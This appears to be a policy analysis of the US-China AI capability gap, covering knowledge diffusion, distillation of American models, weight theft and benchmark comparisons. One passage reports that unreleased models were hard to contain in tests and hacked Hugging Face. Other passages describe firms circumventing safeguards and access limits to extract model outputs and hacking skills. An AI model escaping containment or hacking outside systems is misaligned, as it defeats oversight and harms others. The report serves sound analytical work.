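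Fogelson and colleagues draw the same distinction for export controls. Controls only delay a rival if a capability matters up to some level, but they can preserve a lasting gap if more of the capability is always better. Their chess example suggests how this might apply to military competition. A cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a larger computer adds nothing against human players, but it may still help against another computer. Similarly, a follower could use AI for cyberattacks that breach ordinary systems but not those that the leader's AI defends.

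In these models, the follower's progress depends on shared improvements in chips and algorithms. If the leader could keep most of its discoveries secret, the follower would take much longer to catch up. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the follower would still catch up on scores that have a maximum, as long as some improvements spread.

They also point out that the gap in computing power may not keep growing, because companies need revenue to pay for larger models. The hardware loop has the same weakness. If most customers are satisfied with a cheap model, the leader's companies can't keep increasing their spending, and the loop slows down. A government that wanted the strongest possible AI for its military could pay for the extra chips itself, but it would be funding the lead from taxes instead of from the income the lead produces.

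## How fast knowledge spreads to followers

If the leader's researchers publish a method, or merely show that one exists, a follower can skip much of the work of finding it. Whether a lead built on better AI or more chips will last depends largely on how quickly such knowledge spreads.

### How knowledge leaves the leader

Much of this spread is lawful and unplanned, and happens through published papers, open-weight models and employees who change jobs. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* describes talent transfer and open source as ways the West could gradually lose its lead. It argues that open source could eliminate the software gap between China and the West if the best models were open source. But the best models are still closed, so open weights limit how far a follower can fall behind more than they help it catch up.

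The leader can also learn from followers' open-weight models, since American labs can study Chinese open models as easily as anyone else. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that these models' share of AI use rose from 1.2% at the end of 2024 to 30% during 2025. The figures come from OpenRouter, one platform for using many companies' models, so they may not represent the whole market.

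Even a leader that publishes nothing reveals something when it succeeds, because its rivals learn that an expensive idea works. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out within months of OpenAI's first models that reason at length. OpenAI kept its models' full reasoning hidden, but it couldn't hide the fact that the approach worked. (OpenAI claims that DeepSeek also trained on its outputs, so this may partly be a case of distillation.)

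Following costs less than leading mainly because the follower can skip the failed experiments. Suppose the leader tries ten ideas at $50 million each and one works. The leader has spent $500 million, while a follower that learns which idea worked spends $50 million. That experiment also gets cheaper over time. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, better chips and algorithms raised the effective computing power a dollar buys about fourfold a year. At that rate, repeating a training run seven months later would cost less than half as much.

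Some knowledge is hard to transfer, though. Fogelson and colleagues point out that an innovation may be specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software, so a rival could read all about it and gain very little.

### Catching up with a leader that stops

Gan combines all these channels into one diffusion rate, δ, which is the fraction of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's own research adds a further amount, a.

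This example uses round numbers close to Gan's. The leader gains one point a month on a capability scale. The follower is six points behind and gains at the same rate, so its lag is six months. It gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month.

If the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, rather than the six one might expect, because there is less and less left to copy.

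| Months since the leader stopped | Capability gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then needs another six for the rest.

The exact time follows from a short calculation. The gap shrinks at a rate of a + δ × gap, which is the same as δ × (gap + a/δ). The quantity in brackets therefore shrinks by a constant percentage. In the example, a/δ is 1.5, so this quantity starts at 7.5 and has to fall to 1.5, a fifth of its starting value. In general:

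catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / a)

With the numbers above, this is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months.

Two followers with the same lag can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up, depending on how much they have relied on diffusion rather than their own research. Gan's full model also lets computing power grow and better AI speed up research. In that model, a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to close a six-month lag. A follower that keeps the same pace entirely through its own research needs six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4. A leader that paused for ten months because it thought its rival was mostly copying could lose its lead if the rival was actually doing its own research.

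### When the leader only slows down

If the leader keeps moving at a steady pace, the gap settles, as it did in the earlier ten-point example:

settling level = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / δ

In the example, this is 0.8 divided by 0.133, or six points, so the gap was already stable before the leader stopped. If the leader instead halves its pace, the gap shrinks toward 2.25 points, moving half the remaining distance to that level about every five months. The leader stays ahead, but the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than seven. The follower can overtake only if the leader's pace drops below 0.2 points a month, the speed of the follower's own research.

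This leaves the leader in Gan's scenario with a lot of room to slow down. At full speed, it spends half its computing power on capability research, but it could stay ahead indefinitely with about 0.86%. So little is enough because, at the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research also has diminishing returns, so going 13% as fast takes less than 2% of the computing power that full speed does. If the leader spends only 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

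The leader can also try to slow the follower. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate, δ, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Reducing diffusion has a larger effect if both sides keep racing at steady speeds, because halving δ then doubles the gap's eventual size.

Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

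### Acceleration against diffusion

A one-time increase in the leader's speed widens the gap only up to a limit. If the leader in the example doubles its pace to two points a month, the gap rises to 13.5 points and then stops growing. The lag rises only slightly, from six months to 6.75.

The result is different if the leader's speed keeps growing. In the next table, both states' research speeds double every year, and diffusion still closes 13% of the gap each month.

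| Year | Leader's pace (points a month) | Settling level at current speeds | Actual gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 8.7 | 5 months |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 16.8 | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 33.5 | 4.8 months |

The level at which the gap would settle keeps rising, so the gap never reaches it. After three years, the capability gap has grown more than fivefold, while the lag has fallen from six months to less than five. The gap keeps widening as long as the leader's research advantage keeps growing and δ stays the same.

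But δ may not stay the same, because AI could also help a follower read papers, reproduce experiments and work out how a rival's product was made. If δ doubled whenever research speeds doubled, the settling level in the table would remain at six points. The two governments therefore need to compare how much AI will speed up research with how much it will speed up imitation, and evidence that AI makes researchers faster covers only the first.

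### How uncertain the diffusion rate is

Nobody has measured the rate in Gan's scenario. The two main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is four to eight months behind in raw capabilities but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group expects China to need longer than the current lag because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

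Gan worked backwards from these judgements to the diffusion rate that would make both of them true, so the model shows what the judgements imply but is not independent evidence for them. The result is also sensitive to the lag. Under the simpler formula above, with a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress and closes about 24% of the gap each month. With an eight-month lag, the figures fall to 58% and about 7%.

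At the 10.6% a month in Gan's full model, diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Other researchers assume much slower diffusion. In Sytsma's model for RAND, the technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve at the fastest rate considered. Sytsma based the range of rates on studies of how quickly the value of past research declines, where the standard assumption is 15% a year.

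The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Sytsma's scale is logarithmic and Gan's is not. Still, a fourfold difference suggests that little is known about how fast knowledge spreads. At RAND's fastest rate, the gap in the six-point example would widen to 32 points before leveling off, even if research never accelerated.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found some direct evidence of catch-up between companies. Using data from LM Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, they found that developers improve more in categories where they trail their competitors. Diffusion would produce this pattern, but so would diminishing returns, because a developer that is behind in a category may still have easy improvements to make there. They also found that developers kept their particular strengths, which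 suggests that they weren't simply copying one another. The study compares companies rather than countries, so it can't supply a value for δ.

### Building on the leader's newest model

In Gan's equation, the follower learns from the leader gradually, but access to a finished model could make the process much more sudden. Suppose the leader uses one model to build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower could use it to build a fourth without having built the first two. With enough chips, the follower might even finish before the leader. On this argument, recursive self-improvement does not automatically protect a lead, because the leader may be selling the tool that produces the next advance.

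The leader's companies could keep their best general models for their own researchers and sell weaker models, specialised ones, or products made with AI. They could also ration access, which would work well if automated research needs far more computing power than ordinary customers use. Banning customers from using a model for AI research seems harder, since the company would have to recognise such work and have some legal means of stopping it.

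This reply is convincing for a leader that can bear the losses from holding models back and can protect them from theft. The economic feedback described in the previous section depends on wide use, so a leader that hides its best model slows diffusion but also gives up some income and experience.

Safety rules could help followers catch up faster. AI Futures Project considers letting US companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects companies would then release models to the public before using them in their own research. It sees this as good for society, but a foreign follower could start using the public model for research immediately. Gan simulates a rule of this kind against a racing follower and finds that the leader stays ahead, but the follower's catch-up time falls to 3.9 months at its lowest, compared with 9.9 in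 an unrestricted race. The simulation doesn't let the follower do research with the leader's public models, so the actual catch-up time could be even shorter.

### Evidence from earlier technologies

The atomic bomb shows that a state can have the basic knowledge behind a weapon and still be far from building it. Ord (2022) describes the bomb's development as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the Second World War attempted it. Scientists had published the discovery of nuclear fission before the war, which helped all five start. Only the American project produced a bomb before the war ended, apparently because of the country's industrial capacity.

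In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared when the first and second developers of several strategic technologies succeeded. Such comparisons measure the lag in reaching a single milestone, but not how much further the leader got in the meantime, which matters most if AI progress accelerates.

A short lag could still be decisive if progress is fast enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed gradually. He used "gradually" to mean roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A seven-month lag would then equal about 6 to 58 years of industrial progress, and an army several decades behind would probably lose.

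The weak point is the assumption that the lag stays at seven months while everything else speeds up. If imitation accelerates as much as invention, the lag could shrink to weeks, and the leader's advantage would be no larger than in earlier technological races. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later described one of the original key arguments as importantly flawed and offered an improved version.

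Imitation may also have become harder over time. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, conclude that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. This challenges the general assumption among scholars of international relations that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that they can catch up cheaply by using research others have paid for. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and better communications. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons.

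One reason is that much of the necessary know-how is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. An article in War on the Rocks about the same research cites former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But two cases are a small basis for a general rule, and *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal.

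The argument applies better to some parts of AI than to others. A trained model is a file, and an exact copy works as well as the original on suitable hardware. Nobody can copy a stealth fighter that way. Advanced chips are much more like fighters, because making them requires specialised machines and long experience. Running a very large training job probably also requires much tacit skill. A follower might therefore close a gap in algorithms within months and still be behind in chips years later.

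Even a perfect copy is of limited use to a country that doesn't adopt it widely. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of national power focus too much on invention and too little on how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. Ding also calls this diffusion, though it happens within one country rather than between a leader and a follower. According to The Wire China, Ding thinks the United States is better at this domestic diffusion than China. If so, China could match American models and still fall behind in using them.

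Chinese policymakers also seem to care a lot about adoption. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan said that their goal is to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to reach AGI. Their "AI Plus" initiative, for example, promotes its use in manufacturing, healthcare and government services. A government with this goal loses little by being several months behind, as long as useful models keep arriving. It might therefore expect to do well without a deal even if the capability gap widened, so convincing it that recursive self-improvement will widen the gap might do little to lower its demands.

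## Distillation and espionage

A leader has little control over what rivals learn from published papers or from employees who change jobs. It has more control over distillation and theft, because both require access to its models or computers. How far a lead erodes therefore depends partly on how much of the follower's progress comes from distillation and theft, and on how much of that progress the leader can prevent.

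### What a student model learns

In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the student originally learned to match the probabilities behind the teacher's outputs, but today it usually learns from the teacher's text alone.

Even a small amount of one model's output can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive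 query can be used repeatedly.

Distillation transfers only what shows up in the teacher model's answers. It doesn't reveal which experiments failed, how the teacher's developers chose their data, or how they kept a huge training run going. It also doesn't supply chips or reveal anything about models that the leader hasn't released. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire estimates that distillation lets companies skip a significant part of the training process at almost no cost. They still have to do the rest themselves, which takes computing power.

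### Near the teacher or past it

Experiments suggest that how much a student model gains from distillation depends heavily on the skill. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model learned from the written-out reasoning of three commercial models. Its score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and from 1% to between 12% and 16% on MATH, a harder set. Training on questions and final answers alone brought it to 11% on MATH, so the commercial models' reasoning added only a few points.

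*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measured how much distillation closed the gap between a very small student model and its teacher in summarising text. Distillation closed 92% of the gap in getting the length right, but only 12% in staying faithful to the source. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved most students but did little for some logic tasks, and a stronger teacher didn't reliably help with those.

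These student models are far smaller than the models that leading Chinese labs train, and a larger student could probably learn more. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much Chinese labs have gained, but they suggest that a follower could match the leader in some skills while staying well behind in others.

Imitation alone pulls a student model towards its teacher's level, with no obvious way to surpass it. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, the student outscored its teacher at judging how urgent a text was, but only because the reference labels were skewed. A follower could still get ahead in some areas by learning from several teachers with different strengths, or by using distillation as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, but it lets a model learn from its own attempts at tasks and so find solutions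 that the teacher never showed it.

A teacher model can help with that stage too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to advance research on model design. This goes beyond imitation, because the follower is using the leader's model to help with research.

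But a follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader's progress. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### How much distillation there has been

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused these companies of collecting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, but acknowledged that developers also use it legitimately.

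The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, R1 is weaker evidence that a follower can keep up cheaply on its own.

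The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which counted exchanges (a request to Claude and its response) and traced them to particular companies.

| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
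| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.AI | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic also reported that a seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. Alibaba's traffic alone was more than nine times the total Anthropic disclosed in February for all three companies. OpenAI has made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

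Followers can quickly switch to distilling a newer model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These counts measure how much Chinese companies used Claude, not how much they gained. Some of the traffic had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, and that Z.AI used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic, which supports tighter export controls, has an interest in presenting distillation as important. Its claims about who sent the traffic are more credible than its claims about the effect, because it can see the accounts but not the Chinese companies' training runs.

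### How much it has helped

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials replied that it was a standard way to develop AI. They were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The documents in the Reuters review show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instructions for companies to distil American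 models.

Some independent writers agree with the two people who spoke to Reuters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models gives a student model a useful head start in reasoning, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the ability to distill would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

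Even some American officials who want tougher measures do not think that distillation produces a model as capable as the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The strongest evidence that distillation mattered is the effort companies put into it. Alibaba was unlikely to run up to three million exchanges a day for no benefit. McGuire also notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like it. But a technique can be well worth the effort without being the main reason for a company's progress. The US official's claim goes further than the public evidence. "One factor among several" is a safer description, though it could mean a tenth of the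 progress or nearly half.

A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows once American companies block most distillation. But the new US limits on rented chips began in the same autumn as some of the stronger defences against distillation. If Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, American officials could credit either measure, and it will be hard to tell which one worked.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

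American officials sometimes describe distillation as espionage or theft, but stealing a model's *weights* (its trained parameters) would give a follower much more, including skills that the owner never lets customers use. The follower would still need suitable chips to run the model. Even Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published, needs advanced chips, and McGuire says that almost all the chips hosting it come from American companies.

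Stolen methods, such as training code, experimental results or chip designs, help a follower more slowly than a finished model would, because the follower still has to build a model with them. But they can help it build both its next model and later ones. They may also be harder to use without the tacit skill of the people who developed them.

The campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies described used models' answers rather than their weights. In the clearest public case of stolen methods, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Public cases are a poor guide to how much theft occurs, because thieves try not to leave evidence and victims may prefer to keep quiet.

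Laboratories have become more worried about security as their models improve. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Laboratories also have to guard against the models themselves. Mills reports that the strongest internal models have been difficult to contain in tests, and that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

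### What one theft is worth

A single theft doesn't keep a follower level with the leader for long if the leader goes on improving faster. Suppose the leader gains one point a month and the follower stays six points behind. If diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, the rate in Gan's scenario, the follower gains about 0.64 points a month from diffusion and 0.36 from its own research.

The follower then steals the leader's best model and can use it fully, so the gap falls to zero. With nothing left to copy, the follower gains only 0.36 points in the next month while the leader gains one. As the gap reopens, diffusion starts to help again, and the gap moves back towards six points:

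gap after t months = 6 × (1 − e^(−0.106t))

Half of the gap returns in about six and a half months (ln 2 / 0.106). The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the follower steals the leader's newest model every year. In the other, it steals only once, but the stolen model makes the follower's research 50% faster from then on.

| Months after the first theft | Gap after one theft | Gap with a theft every year | Gap if the theft also speeds up research |
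|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 4.3, then 0 | 3.1 |
| 18 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.5 | 4.3, then 0 | 4.0 |

With a theft every year, the gap averages about 2.6 points, less than half its original size. If the follower's research speeds up, the gap settles at about 4.3 points instead of six. If the stolen model let the follower do research as fast as the leader, which would probably require a similar supply of chips, the gap would not reopen at all. Stolen methods would have a similar lasting effect to the extent that they sped up the follower's research.

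Slow diffusion makes a single theft more valuable. At the fastest diffusion rate in Sytsma's model for RAND, which halves a gap in 2.3 years, a gap closed by theft would take 2.3 years to return to half its original size. A government that thinks knowledge spreads slowly should therefore worry more about theft than one that thinks rivals will soon learn everything anyway.

The effect of a theft also depends on its timing. A theft just before the leader automates its research could let both states start accelerating together, so the leader can't dismiss a theft just because its effects will fade. But if the leader's research advantage keeps growing, the gap will eventually become larger than it was before the theft, so a follower that expects the leader to speed up can't rely on one stolen model.

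### What the leader can do, and what it costs

Banning accounts is the simplest defence against distillation, but banned users can switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. Many such accounts belong to resellers. Lawfare reports that these resellers also serve students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resale market would therefore probably survive even if AI companies stopped buying from it.

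Stricter identity checks would catch more resellers but would also inconvenience honest customers. As another defence, the US agencies suggested giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Companies can also show less of a model's reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training other models. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but they still learned something. Customers also lose a way to check the model's work.

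One company's defences may send distillers to another company. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to extract hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. McGuire doubts the United States can stop distillation completely and would rather deny China the computing power it needs for the rest of training.

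The most effective defence is to keep the best models away from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the general public can use. OpenAI and Anthropic may also withhold more models over safety concerns. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

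A leader that withholds a model forgoes income and experience, and doesn't remove every danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding also makes theft more attractive. If the public model is three months behind the internal one, a follower that copies only public models stays further back, but a thief who takes the internal weights gains those three months. A leader that withholds models to protect its lead therefore has to spend more on guarding them.

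### A forecast that the leader can change

Forecasts that the follower will keep catching up usually assume that the follower will keep its access to the leader's models. The six-point example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the leader stops all distillation without slowing down, and the follower finds no substitute. The leader gains one point a month, so the gap in points equals the lag in months.

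| Share of diffusion that comes from distillation | Lag now | Lag after a year | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 months | 7.2 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 8.8 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 10.9 months | 24 months |

These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real share. "One factor among several" might correspond to the first row and "the main reason" to the last. The US official and the people who know Chinese developers disagree about the past, but their views lead to very different forecasts. If American officials believe the last row and think they can cut off distillation, they will expect a much larger lead and ask for more in a deal today. Chinese officials who believe the first row will see no reason to concede more.

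The table exaggerates what the leader can achieve, because the leader can withdraw only part of this access. If it stopped only half of the distillation, the eventual lag in the last row would be 9.6 months instead of 24. The follower could also use other teacher models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT, and may be easier to learn from. A follower that lost access would also probably put more effort into its own research. If that research became 50% faster, the eventual lag in the last row would fall to about 17 months.

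However, the leader may also be speeding up its research. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先?* ("Why Are American AI Models Ahead Again?"), points out that stronger American models used to help Chinese companies by giving them better models to learn from. American companies are now restricting that help while using the same models to build the next generation. If both trends continue, the gap could become a lasting difference in research speed, though 祁 sees too little evidence to say that it already has.

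A follower that expects to catch up should therefore ask how much of its recent progress it could have made without American models. Its own laboratories know far more about this than anyone in Washington. But they have little reason to admit that they depend on distillation, because doing so would show the leader which access to cut off and weaken the follower's position in any negotiation.

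## What the measured gap shows and how each side reads it

Outsiders can't see how much of a laboratory's progress is its own, so both governments judge the trend largely from test scores. No scale covers the whole period from 2023 to December 2026. Arena turns people's votes between two models' answers into ratings like those in chess. LiveBench, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index each combine many tests into one score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test Chinese models themselves.

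| Date | Scale | Chinese model | Distance from the US frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arena | ChatGLM-6B | More than 300 points |
| February 2025 | Arena | DeepSeek R1 | 5 points |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Various | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Arena | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 points |
| April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
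| June 2026 | UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, hacking | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of a 32-step attack, against 28.5 |
| September 2026 | LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 against 65 |

### Votes and test scores

The Arena ratings for 2025 and 2026 come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". The 2023 starting point comes from Fortune (2026). On a chess rating scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of the votes. A 39-point lead means winning about 56%, so by March 2026 people preferred the best American model only slightly more often than the best Chinese one.

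Stanford HAI also expresses the 39 points as a gap of 2.7%. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a chess rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two fluent answers is correct. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rating partly reflects adaptation to Arena.

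Epoch AI's data show the gap growing in late 2025, when Arena showed the two countries close together. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on the Capabilities Index, two points below Grok 4 from the US company xAI. That difference was well within the margin of error. Chinese models released in September, November and December also scored about 145, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November, widening the gap to about nine points.

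### What the government tests found

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) tested the same model and put it eight months behind. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that the difference comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths contests (average of three) | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
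| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

Easy tests make the gap between two models look small. Suppose one model has three times another's odds of solving any given task. On an easy test where the weaker model solves 95% of the tasks, the stronger one solves about 98%, a gap of three points. On a hard test where the weaker model solves 25%, the same advantage puts the stronger one at 50%, a gap of 25 points.

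CAISI allows for this by estimating each task's difficulty along with each model's ability. On the combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Developers may also have trained their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI kept its program-rewriting test private and used puzzles that few outsiders had seen. It also chose its tests before it had any results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

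CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag two months later. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched one released four months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model higher, roughly between two of Anthropic's newest models. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored much lower than an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6.

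UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks. In 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. UK AISI cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

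Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models' average lag on Epoch AI's general index had risen slightly, from three months to four. Open models could have been catching up in hacking while falling slightly further behind elsewhere. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells closed models, but the larger lag on long attacks is consistent with it.

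Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model when it came out in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and ran only a few tests, all of hacking, so the results don't show how far behind Kimi K3 was in other fields.

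Chinese officials have some reason to distrust these figures. CAISI belongs to the US government, and its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But British and American testers both found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks. The United Kingdom is an American ally, so Chinese officials would find a joint test with Chinese researchers more convincing.

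### Autumn 2026

On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, which compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench. The group had put the gap at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported 6% for June.

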